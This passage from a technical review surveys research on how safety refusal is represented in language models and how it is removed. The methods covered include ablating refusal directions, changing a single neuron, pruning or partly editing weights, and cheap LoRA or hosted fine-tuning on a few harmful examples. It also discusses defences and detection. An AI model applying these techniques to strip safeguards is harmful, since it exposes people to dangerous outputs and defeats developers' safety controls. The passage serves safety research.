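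If this is right, an edit can remove nearly all of a model's refusal while leaving its recognition of harm in place. Fine-tuning seems to do the same. After Zhao and colleagues trained the models to accept harmful requests, the harmfulness signal for those requests barely changed. Some evidence also suggests that the signal exists before safety fine-tuning. In the four pretrained models that Arditi and colleagues checked, harmful requests already produced activations much more aligned with the refusal direction than harmless requests did. Safety training may largely connect an existing signal to refusal, and an edit would then break that connection.

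An operator could use the surviving signal to detect harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe requests. On persuasion-based requests that Qwen2 had complied with, the detector was right 75% of the time and Llama Guard 17.8%. Llama Guard did better on requests wrapped in jailbreak templates, with 91.4% accuracy to the detector's 53.5%. A service that lets users write activations would have to read the signal before applying their changes, because shifting activations backward along the harmfulness direction made the models classify harmful requests as harmless.

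### One direction or several

Researchers agree that removing one direction from a model's activations has a large effect on refusal, but they disagree about whether that direction accounts for all of the model's refusal behavior. If it doesn't, an attacker can gain more from further edits.

If refusal depends on one direction, removing that direction should remove almost all refusal, and removing more should add almost nothing. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* by removing between one and five dimensions from a Llama and a Qwen model. Removing one was enough for ordinary refusals of harmful requests, though with 50 requests per condition, the tests could have missed a small benefit from removing more. They also found that different extraction methods gave distinct directions that worked about equally well.

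When the models were instructed to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion, removing even five dimensions did not reliably stop them from refusing. Llama kept refusing and Qwen's replies became incoherent. Ablation seems to remove the refusals that safety training produces, but not all refusals caused by a prompt.

Wollschläger and colleagues argue that refusal occupies a cone. Take a few perpendicular directions b₁ to bₙ and combine them in any amounts that are not negative:

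r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

Every direction built this way should affect refusal. All the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models tested had cones of up to five dimensions. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, and this happened faster in small models than in large ones.

A cone of directions does not necessarily mean that the model has several separate mechanisms. Even if two directions are perpendicular in the layer where they are measured, later layers mix their effects, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one could weaken the other in those layers. They therefore looked for directions that stayed equally present in the activations when the others were ablated, and found several. In a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, the attack success rate rose each time they ablated more of these directions at once. With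 four or more ablated, it was higher than with the single direction calculated from averages.

On this view, one edit leaves some refusal behind and further edits can remove it. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) also reports higher attack success from removing several related directions than from removing one. This is hard to reconcile with the view that refusal generally depends on a single direction. The practical difference may be small, because removing more directions can only help where the first edit leaves some refusal, and on Llama-3 8B the first edit left a refusal score of 0.01.

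How much refusal remains depends on which kinds of refusal are tested. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models, including refusals of hate speech, unqualified professional advice, questions with missing information and requests that treat the model as human. The directions were clearly different, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular). Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusal of both harmful and harmless requests. The style of refusal varied, with one direction producing moral disapproval and another producing reminders that the model has no body.

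Removing the directions gave less uniform results. The table shows the share of previously refused requests that each model stopped refusing.

| Model | Range for directions from one kind of refusal | Direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.9% to 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 14.1% to 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.0% to 14.1% | 81.1% |

The mixed direction is still a single direction, so this result supports the simple view more than it first appears to. But the low figures for Llama-3 8B are far from the near-total removal that Arditi and colleagues found in the same model. Joad and colleagues used a broader set of refusals and computed their directions from fewer prompts, and either difference could explain some of the gap. Their results also vary with the test. In another comparison, ablating a direction taken from safety refusals suppressed most safety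 refusals, but refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 remained for requests that were incomplete, impossible or addressed to the model as a person.

Their explanation is that refusals share a core of internal features, with additional features for particular topics and styles, so each direction is a different mixture of these features. This fits most of the evidence and suggests that an attacker who computes a direction from a narrow set of requests will get a worse edit than one who uses a broad set.

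*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that capturing 80% of the variation in activations takes substantially more dimensions for mistaken refusals of harmless requests than for refusals of harmful ones. A developer can still reduce these mistakes with ablation, the same operation an attacker uses, applied to a different direction. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) describes computing a "false refusal" direction, removing whatever it shares with the true refusal direction, and ablating the rest, so that the model keeps refusing harmful requests.

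### Where zero is

Ablation sets the component along r to zero, which assumes that zero means "no refusal". Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that it often doesn't. An affine function is a linear one plus a constant, and the constant here is the ordinary level of the component when a model is answering a harmless request. They correct the formula by putting that level back:

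h′ = h − r(r·h) + r(r·h₀)

The vector h₀ is the average for harmless requests. In the earlier example it was (1, 0.5), so r·h₀ = 1 and the corrected result is (1.44, −1.08) + (0.6, 0.8) = (2.04, −0.28). Its component along r is now 1, the same as for an average harmless request.

For many models, zero is close enough to the normal value that the correction makes little difference to whether refusal disappears. It mattered a great deal in a recurrent model, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back over all of it. Plain ablation made that model produce strings of numbers and fragments. With the correction, it answered a harmful request fluently. Marshall and colleagues tested their method on ten models and report this kind of collapse in one.

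The affine view is compatible with a single refusal direction. It predicts that one edit can remove most refusal if it moves activations to the right place, and that an edit that moves them to the wrong place will break the model. A developer who tests only plain ablation and gets gibberish could easily mistake the gibberish for robust refusal.

### Across languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a direction computed from English requests also works in 13 other languages, using models from four families. They translated harmful requests into each language, translated the replies back into English, and used WildGuard to label them as refusals or not.

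The models differed in how safe they were at the start. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Gemma 2 9B ranged from 0.4% in English to 7.9% in Korean for most languages, but complied with 56.6% in Yoruba. Safety training had hardly any effect in Yoruba on any of the three models in this first test.

Ablating the English direction sharply raised compliance in all the languages where the models had refused reliably. Even in Yoruba, where the models had refused less often, it raised Gemma's compliance from about 57% to 87%. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests also brought compliance close to 90% or above it in the other languages, in all three models the researchers tried them on.

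The refusal directions for different languages are nearly parallel, which explains why one can be used in place of another. In languages where models refuse less often, their activations seem to separate harmful from harmless requests poorly, so the refusal signal is weak. Better multilingual safety training could fix that, but if it strengthens the same shared direction, one edit would still remove refusal in every language.

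### A single neuron

Each neuron in a feed-forward block holds one number, its activation, for each token, and some blocks contain tens of thousands of neurons. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) report in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* that changing the activation of one neuron was enough to suppress refusal in seven Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights. On 100 harmful requests, the average attack success rate was 91.7%, against 93.1% for directional ablation. A second judge gave 91.9% and 91.6%, so there is no real difference between the two methods. The Qwen3 models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, so the result may not carry over to models that reason before they answer.

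The simplest version lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by an average of 8.8 percentage points, and by 18.2 points for the largest model. A version that adapted to each prompt lowered scores by 0.6 points and still succeeded 90.4% of the time. Directional ablation lowered scores by 0.3 points.

Kazemi and colleagues found several neurons in the same model that could each suppress refusal when changed alone, so this does not mean that refusal is stored in one neuron. A neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, and every later layer reads that stream. A large enough change to one neuron's activation can therefore alter behaviour that many parts of the model normally produce together. The simplest version also reduced the model's general ability, which suggests that it disturbed much besides refusal.

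Given this result, an operator cannot make it safe for outside researchers to change activations just by limiting how many they can change at a time. Allowing only changes that the operator has checked in advance would be safer, but it would also prevent much of the research they want access for.

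## Changing only some of the weights

If an attacker can edit only some of the matrices that write to the residual stream, the others can still write the refusal signal. The amount of refusal lost has varied widely between experiments. In Llama-2 chat models, deleting less than 3% of the weights, chosen from across the model, ended nearly all refusal. In a much larger model, removing the refusal direction from one whole group of weights lowered the refusal rate by only 2 to 15 percentage points. The share of the weights an attacker can change seems to matter less than where those weights are and what the attacker can do to them.

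### The 3% figure

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched the Llama-2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion weights for weights that matter for refusal and for little else. They estimated how much setting each weight to zero would change the model's refusals of harmful requests, and how much it would change its answers to ordinary instructions. They counted a weight as safety-critical if it scored high on the first estimate but not on the second. Setting these weights to zero, less than 3% of the total, raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%. When they also used jailbreaks, setting less than 1% to zero was enough.

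The result for ranks was similar. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. The matrix's rank is the smallest number of pieces needed. The matrices in the smaller model have ranks of up to 4,096, and removing fewer than 100 pieces, about 2.5%, was enough to weaken refusal badly. One such edit gave an attack success rate of 0.71 in ordinary use and above 0.9 with jailbreaks, while the average score on six tests of general ability stayed at 0.58.

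The 3% edits did more damage than that. Wei and colleagues report that average accuracy stayed above 0.5, but guessing would score roughly 0.38, because three of the six tests offer two possible answers and the other three offer about four. A fall from 0.58 to 0.5 would therefore remove about two fifths of the model's margin over guessing. Their attack success rate also counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so nonsense from a damaged model would have counted as a successful attack.

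The 3% figure measures how much an attacker can remove while keeping the model usable, not how much of the model produces refusal. When the researchers deleted the weights with the highest refusal scores, without sparing those that matter for ordinary instructions, refusal disappeared but accuracy fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. Many of the weights that matter most for refusal are evidently also needed for other tasks, which makes sense, because detecting that a request is harmful requires first interpreting it.

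The method picks its candidates row by row from the model's weight matrices, so the weights it selects are spread throughout the model. It therefore could not have shown that changing a single layer is enough. An attacker allowed to change 3% of the weights would still have to find the right 3%, and scoring the weights requires running the whole model. Someone who held only a few layers could not compute the scores or change most of the weights.

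Wei and colleagues also tried the reverse, freezing the safety-critical weights and fine-tuning the rest. Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless examples can unintentionally weaken its refusal. With 100 such examples, the attack success rate rose to 0.94. It still rose to 0.89 when 67% of the weights were frozen, starting with those that scored highest for safety. Freezing helped only when the fine-tuning was very light. With 10 examples, it cut the rate from 0.53 to 0.23. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new ways to bypass the original safety mechanism. Freezing the safety-critical weights therefore does not reliably preserve refusal, even though deleting a few of them can remove it.

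### Looking for the same weights twice

If refusal depended on a fixed set of weights, a method for finding those weights should select the same ones whichever collection of harmful requests it uses. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten collections and four published methods, including the scores that Wei and colleagues used. They measured overlap as the number of weights in all ten selections divided by the number in at least one, so a value of 1 would mean that the selections were identical.

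With the scores from Wei and colleagues, the overlap ranged from 0.28 to 0.72 across four models with 7 to 13 billion weights. It fell to between 0.15 and 0.37 when the researchers excluded weights that also matter for ordinary instructions, the step that produces the 3% figure. A method that selects whole neurons had lower overlap, at 0.14 to 0.19 after the same exclusion. A fourth method is meant to find a run of consecutive "safety layers", but Li and colleagues could not reproduce its results.

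They conclude that current methods do not find a stable safety region. That seems right, although an overlap of 0.15 is well above chance, since ten random selections of 3% of the weights would have almost no weights in common. But some of the overlap may have little to do with safety. Both scores multiply by the size of the weight, so large weights tend to score high on any text. This is probably one reason the overlap falls when weights that matter for ordinary instructions are left out.

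The selections also depend on the subject of the requests. When each collection covered one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, collections with more similar content tended to produce more similar selections (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77). This fits Joad and colleagues' finding that refusals on different topics involve different mixtures of features.

Li and colleagues offer several explanations. The mechanism for refusal may be spread out and vary with the input, it may have a core without a clear boundary, or other parts of the model may take over when one part is missing. An attacker has little need to know which is true, because any set of weights that works will do, and there may be many. A developer who wants to lock a few weights and release the rest has a harder problem, because nobody yet knows which weights to lock.

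### Putting refusal into a model that lacks it

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights into two models that had little safety training from safety-trained versions of the same models. One was a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, with 7 billion weights and 28 layers, and the other was Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights and 32 layers. The two versions of each model have the same design, so a matrix from one fits exactly into the other.

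For each of three benchmarks, the researchers kept up to 30 harmful requests that the safety-trained model had refused and the original model had answered. A complete transplant should therefore produce close to 30 refusals, compared with close to 0 without a transplant. The researchers read all the replies themselves, so the counts do not depend on an automated judge. The table gives the number of refusals out of 30 on each benchmark.

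| Weights transplanted | DeepSeek–Qwen pair | Llama pair |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward weights, all layers | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |
| Attention weights, all layers | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| All weights in the first half of the layers | 8, 11, 10 | 18, 2, 10 |
| All weights in the second half of the layers | 9, 11, 18 | 0, 2, 0 |

Feed-forward weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention weights in every comparison. When the researchers repeated the test on the DeepSeek–Qwen pair with 100 new requests chosen in the same way, they got 61 refusals from the feed-forward weights and 8 from the attention weights. The feed-forward weights also transferred most of the unwanted caution, making the model refuse 33 of 100 harmless requests, compared with 2 for the attention weights.

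The feed-forward blocks in these two designs contain roughly four to seven times as many weights as the attention blocks, so size alone could account for much of the difference. The result therefore does not mean that an individual feed-forward weight matters more for refusal than an individual attention weight. The test also used only requests on which the two models in a pair disagreed, and the proportions might be different for a broader set.

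Zong and colleagues then divided the feed-forward weights into groups of four layers and added the groups one at a time, each time choosing the one that increased refusals most. They chose layers 8 to 11 first in all six searches (two pairs, three benchmarks), but in two of the searches this group only tied for the most refusals. In one of those two, no group produced any refusals on its own, so the choice was decided by a tie-break based on harmless answers other than refusals. In the 100-request test on the DeepSeek–Qwen pair, layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals and the next best group produced 11. The middle of the network may well matter somewhat more than the rest, but these results are modest evidence for it.

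There is better evidence that the groups do not act independently. In the Llama pair, transplanting the eight groups separately produced a total of 3 refusals on the first benchmark, while transplanting them together produced 21. On the third benchmark, the totals were 1 and 17. The DeepSeek–Qwen pair shows the opposite pattern on the third benchmark, where the separate transplants produced a total of 47 refusals but the combined transplant produced 27 out of a possible 30.

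Zong and colleagues place more emphasis on the finding that, in five of the six searches, adding another group at some point reduced the number of refusals. In one search, refusals fell from 24 with six groups to 19 with all seven. But most of the drops were only one or two refusals out of 30, and the models' responses were partly random, so some of the drops are probably noise. In the 100-request test, adding the last group reduced refusals from 64 to 61.

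### Installing refusal and removing it

The transplants show which weights are enough to install refusal, but an attacker may be able to remove it by changing completely different weights.

As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose three sources each add 3 to a signal, and the model refuses if the total is at least 2. The total is 9 with all three sources, 6 with two and 3 with one, so the model stops refusing only when all three are removed. Someone who tested the sources by removing them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, even though adding any one of them to a model that had none would make it refuse.

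Now suppose refusal needs a total of 8. One or two sources could not install it, because two give only 6. But removing any one source from the complete model would end refusal.

A group of weights could therefore add a lot of refusal to the original model even if removing it from the safety-trained model would have no effect, and the reverse is also possible. Zong and colleagues suggest that the concentration they found helps explain why safety training breaks so easily, but transplants in one direction are not enough to establish this. They would also have to put original weights into the safety-trained model and see whether it stopped refusing, which they did not do.

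Installing refusal can also be harder than removing it because the model has to refuse only when a request is harmful. Adding a fixed amount of the refusal direction to every input doesn't restore that ability. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) describes attempts to repair a compromised Llama model by adding the refusal direction from the clean version back into its activations. The best attempt brought the refusal rate to 37%, compared with 92% in the clean model, but it also made the model refuse 66% of plainly harmless requests. The clean model had refused none of these.

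The same work copied activations from the clean model into the compromised one while both processed the same request. In a Llama and a Yi model, copying only the component along one direction had at most 39% of the effect of copying the whole vector. In an OLMo model with 13 billion weights, it had 89% of the effect at one layer and the full effect at another. Whether one direction is enough to restore refusal seems to depend on the model.

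### Three groups of weights in a 320-billion-weight model

Shi and colleagues tested removal directly on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. Most of the model's layers have 288 experts and use eight for each token. The researchers sorted the weights that write to the residual stream into three groups: attention, the feed-forward weights that every token uses ("dense and shared"), and the experts. They then removed the refusal direction from the output of every combination of groups while the model ran, which has the same effect as an ideal edit to those weights.

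The table shows refusal rates on 256 harmful requests that they had not used to find the direction.

| Groups edited | Refusal rate | Drop from the unedited model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.949 | – |
| Dense and shared | 0.934 | 0.016 |
| Attention | 0.910 | 0.039 |
| Experts | 0.801 | 0.148 |
| Attention, dense and shared | 0.883 | 0.066 |
| Experts, dense and shared | 0.654 | 0.295 |
| Attention and experts | 0.408 | 0.541 |
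| All three | 0.173 | 0.776 |

Editing the three groups of weights separately lowered the refusal rate by 0.016, 0.039 and 0.148, a total of 0.203. Editing all three together lowered it by 0.776. The difference of 0.573, about 74% of the combined effect, appeared only when the groups were edited together. Editing the experts alone removed about 16% of the original refusal rate, and editing all three groups removed about 82%.

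The number of weights in a group poorly predicts how much refusal drops when they are edited. The experts account for 99% of the matrices that write to the residual stream, but editing only the experts lowers refusal by 0.148, which leaves most of it in place. Editing the attention weights as well, a tiny share of the matrices, increases the drop to 0.541. The smallest effect in the table, 0.016, could be due to chance.

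This looks like the first version of the toy example, in which several sources write the same signal and any of them can sustain refusal, except that removing two real groups did have an effect. This could be because requests differ in how strongly they trigger the signal, so the one remaining group may not be enough for a borderline request. The later parts of the model may also compensate. If an edit stops the attention blocks from writing the signal, the experts can still detect a harmful request from other information in the stream and write the signal. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and Shi and colleagues say that it does not show where the model represents refusal.

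They also edited the stored weights in all three groups and tested the result on seven benchmarks of harmful requests. The refusal rate fell by 41 to 89 percentage points, or 52% to 92% of its original value. Removing a random direction instead of the refusal direction had essentially no effect, so general disturbance to the model does not explain the result. Four tests of ability showed no detectable change, though the results on one of them are consistent with a drop of 3.7 points.

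The edited model's remaining refusals were concentrated in certain subjects. On one benchmark it still refused 62% of requests about violence, 50% of those about sexual content and 48% of those about hate and harassment, compared with 15% for illegal goods and services. On another it refused none of the 31 requests about cybercrime and 3 of the 19 about chemical and biological harm. These samples are small (the 62% comes from 26 requests), but the pattern suggests that the remaining refusals would offer little protection against the most dangerous uses.

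Shi and colleagues tried to eliminate the remaining refusal by finding directions from the resistant subjects alone and removing between one and twelve dimensions at a time. The refusal rate on new requests about those subjects fell from 0.986 to between 0.20 and 0.47. Removing more dimensions did not reliably lower the rate further and left more replies unfinished at the length limit, which lowers the refusal rate without producing an answer. Nobody knows what causes the refusals that persist.

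The researchers work at Continuum AI, and the study is part of OrcaRouter Research, which also published the edited model. They therefore have some interest in showing that the edit works, although they report its failures in detail. All of the results come from one model, and nobody has yet measured whether other large mixture-of-experts models are as redundant.

### When part of the model is enough

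Smaller models have redundancy too, but not enough to force an attacker to change everything. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) studied four models with about 2 to 24 billion weights. They removed the refusal direction from the outputs of only selected attention and feed-forward blocks. They compared this with removing the direction from the whole residual stream at the most effective layer.

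Editing between 28% and 48% of the blocks before that layer achieved 88% to 101% of the standard attack success rate. The researchers then edited only the remaining blocks, which were the majority. This had almost no effect on two of the models (1.6% and 3.3% attack success), but attack success reached 17.8% in a Mistral model and 34.6% in a Qwen model. Those last two models seem to have a main mechanism that is enough by itself and a weaker version of the signal in the other blocks.

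Changing fewer weights can even work better for an attacker, because it can do less damage to the model's abilities. In one of the four models, editing all the earlier blocks lowered scores by 22.4 percentage points on the MMLU knowledge test and 28.1 points on school mathematics. A narrower edit, which changed only the selected blocks and about half of the dimensions in each, lowered them by about 2.0 and 1.4 points. In the other three models, both kinds of edit did little damage.

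Siu and colleagues also measured how much each block contributes to the refusal direction. The largest single contributions came from attention blocks, while feed-forward blocks made smaller ones spread over many layers, and some worked against the direction. Feed-forward weights mattered far more in the transplants by Zong and colleagues, but those tested which weights carry the changes made by safety training, not which blocks produce the signal in a finished model. If pretrained attention blocks already separate harmful requests from harmless ones, safety training may change them little, and transplanting them would then add little. This explanation would fit the evidence that the harmfulness signal exists before safety training, but nobody has tested it on the same models.

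In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) identified the smallest sufficient part of a model in any of these studies. They worked with connections, meaning the contribution that one block's output makes to a later block's input. They examined 260,956 connections in part of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, ranked them by how much each helped to build up the refusal signal, and took the top 3,000, just over 1%. Replacing the normal values along those connections with values from a run without the refusal direction cut refusal from 93.8% to 20.3% on 64 harmful requests. When they instead kept normal values only on those 3,000 connections, the model refused 95.3% of the time.

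Disrupting equally large random sets of connections hardly changed how strongly the model leaned toward refusing, so the effect depends on which connections are chosen. Choosing them required full access to the model's internals. The experiment changed the connections while the model ran. An attacker who can edit only weights could not reproduce this selection exactly, because a single weight matrix feeds many connections.

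Some research on mixture-of-experts models suggests less redundancy than Shi and colleagues found. *SafeStart* (2026) cites several studies in which refusal depended on a few experts and on the routers that choose which experts process each token. Switching off those experts left accuracy largely intact. These results may be compatible with Shi and colleagues' findings, because they left the routers unchanged and removed only one direction from each expert's output. Switching off an expert removes everything it does, including any work that helps later layers recognise a harmful request.

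*SafeStart* is about operators who may remove refusal unintentionally. To save computing power, some run fewer experts per token than the developer intended, which can make the model give step-by-step instructions it would otherwise refuse to give. Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal the problem.

### How a tiny change can still be enough

Very small changes can remove refusal, which is surprising if several parts of a model can each sustain it. Kazemi and colleagues suppressed refusal through a single neuron. *PRISONBREAK* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) reports that corrupting very few of the bits that store a model's weights can make it answer most harmful requests. This attack appears to work by a different mechanism from other attacks.

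This is partly because an attacker can counteract the signal instead of removing its sources. In the toy example, an attacker could leave all three sources in place and add a fourth that contributes −8, which would lower the total from 9 to 1, below the 2 that refusal needs. Redundancy protects against the loss of some sources, but not against a strong enough opposing signal. A large enough change to very few numbers can produce one.

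A small change can also affect many parts of a model. The 3% of weights that Wei and colleagues deleted came from matrices throughout the model, so the deletion could weaken many sources at once. A low-rank adapter can do the same with few added weights. By contrast, the experts in the 320-billion-weight model make up nearly all of the relevant matrices, but editing them leaves the attention blocks unchanged.

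It also matters where in the model the attacker can make changes. An attacker who can change the residual stream after most of the blocks have written to it can alter their contributions all at once. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found a similar effect when restoring refusal. After disrupting the 3,000 connections, they restored only the component along the refusal direction, which is a single number for each token, at one layer. This recovered about 94% of the model's lost tendency to refuse, so the connections had affected refusal mainly through that component.

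For this reason, the small drops that Shi and colleagues measured for single groups of weights don't show that a developer can safely let users edit only part of a model. Removing the refusal direction from the attention weights lowered refusal by 0.039, but an attacker who can set those weights freely could try to make them write an opposing signal. The figure is therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum for how much such an attacker could lower refusal. Nobody has reported trying this on the same model. An attacker would normally have to train the weights they can access to find suitable values.

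## Fine-tuning with limited access

To fine-tune a model, an attacker supplies requests paired with the answers they want, and training adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable. Someone who has downloaded the model can adjust every weight. Other attackers may be able to train only a small adapter, or may only be able to send examples to a provider that holds the weights and runs the training. In experiments, neither limit has done much to preserve refusal, though a provider that runs the training has several chances to intervene.

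### How few numbers an adapter changes

A low-rank adapter leaves a weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the step computes

h = Wx + BAx

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A is 16 by 4,096 and B is 4,096 by 16. Each contains 65,536 numbers, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as W contains.

The product BA has the same dimensions as W and can change every entry in it, but its rank is at most 16. That is more than enough to remove refusal. The weight edit that matches directional ablation subtracts r rᵀW from each matrix, a rank-1 change, so an adapter could reproduce it exactly with 8,192 numbers per matrix of this size. Training may well find a different solution.

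Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, trained adapters for Llama-2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They used one GPU and spent less than $200, including the cost of generating the training examples. On 783 harmful questions in seven categories, the original 70-billion-weight model refused 744 and the altered one refused 5, so F is about 0.99. A person read all of the altered model's replies to catch refusals that phrase matching had missed. The test also had 103 questions about copyright, a subject absent from the training examples. Including them brought the refusal rate to 1.9%, which implies about 12 refusals on copyright, so the effect of the fine-tuning carried over to a new subject, but less completely. Scores on two tests of general ability rose by 0.01 each.

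The cost soon fell much further. According to *Badllama 3* (2024), removing refusal took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 and minutes in 2024. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, standard methods took 45 minutes and cost under $2.50. The resulting adapter is less than 100 megabytes, small enough to share easily.

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) found that training an adapter weakened safety more than training all the weights did. The tests used LLaVA models, which take images as well as text, and both methods used the same data, which contained some harmful examples. The paper's suggested explanation is that adapters learn more efficiently from small amounts of data. After the researchers removed the harmful examples, the two methods gave similar results.

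### Ten examples, or none that are harmful

A customer who can only submit data has even less control. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested this level of access in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, where the only training setting they could choose was the number of passes over the data. They ran the same tests on a downloaded Llama-2 chat model with 7 billion weights.

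The models then responded to 330 harmful requests that were not in the training data and covered 11 kinds of prohibited use. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the table counts only a score of 5 as a successful attack. The last two rows show results after fine-tuning on widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. The rates before fine-tuning vary because the system prompts were different.

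| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8%, 88.8% | 0.3%, 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8%, 87.0% | 0.3%, 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8%, 91.8% | 0.3%, 80.0% |
| Ordinary instructions, first collection | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
| Ordinary instructions, second collection | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |

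Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples removed its safety training almost as well as using a hundred, and the fine-tuning job cost less than $0.20. The model can't have learned much about weapons or fraud from ten examples. It seems to have learned to answer harmful requests in general, including those on subjects the examples didn't cover.

The results of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions matter more for honest customers, who may weaken a model's refusals without realising it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggest that this may happen because the model forgets some of its safety training, or because training it to be helpful conflicts with training it to refuse. This fine-tuning consistently weakened protection against requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than protection in other categories, so a customer who tested only for violent or hateful content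 could miss most of the damage.

### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

These early studies used models that are now old, and each used only a few training set-ups. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering. Six train the model on harmful data, two train it on harmless data, and one disturbs its activations at run time.

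The researchers tried 40 configurations for each pairing of a model with an attack. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. The limit matters because an attack can raise the harmfulness score by badly damaging the model. Without the limit, the most harmful configuration of full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the test from 59% to 18%.

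The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and combines whether a reply complies, how specific it is, and how convincing it is. Because the score is not a share of requests, it is not directly comparable with the percentages from 2023.

Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack, including five models with extra training meant to resist tampering. The most effective kind of attack averaged 0.84 across all the models. Training all the weights on harmful data averaged 0.82 and training an adapter averaged 0.81, so restricting an attacker to an adapter provides essentially no protection. Fine-tuning on harmless data did less damage. An ordinary Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after the malicious attacks.

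Larger models were no more resistant to fine-tuning either. In preliminary tests with adapters, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion version, and a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the smaller version.

The best of 40 noisy results will usually look somewhat better than a typical one. It is the right figure for someone who downloads the model, because they can also try 40 times and keep the best result. A customer of a hosted service would have to submit and pay for 40 jobs, all visible to the provider, so the benchmark probably overstates what most customers could achieve.

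### Why so little training is enough

In *TamperBench* and the 2023 experiments, a small amount of fine-tuning undid safety training that had required far more data. The best-known explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

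A model's probability of writing a particular answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token)

To use invented numbers, if a pretrained model produces the first token of a harmful answer with probability 0.5, and the rest of the answer given that token with probability 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of 0.4. Safety training could lower the first probability to 0.001 and leave the second unchanged, which reduces the product to 0.0008. The model now looks safe, but an attacker only has to restore the probability of the first token.

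Real safety-trained models resemble this. The safety-trained Llama-2 7B opened its responses to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time. Qi, Panda and colleagues then made the pretrained version, which had no safety training, start its replies with a refusal phrase. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. So pretraining had already taught the model how to continue a refusal, and safety training only needed to teach it to start one. They also found that the next-token probabilities of pretrained and safety-trained models differed much more at the first few tokens of harmful answers than later on.

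The usual training objective helps explain this. For each token in a training example, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. An unexpected token with p = 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6, while an expected one with p = 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 and hardly changes the weights. When a pretrained model learns to refuse, the opening words of the refusal are unexpected and the later ones are predictable. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this claim for two common training methods, assuming that later tokens are almost certain. In the two pretrained Llama models they measured, the average probability of later tokens levelled off at around 0.5, so the theorem describes an idealised case.

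Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmful answers works the same way in reverse. The compliant opening is now the improbable part, so it causes the largest updates. Qi, Panda and colleagues tracked this while fine-tuning Llama-2 7B on 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's probabilities changed most at the earliest tokens.

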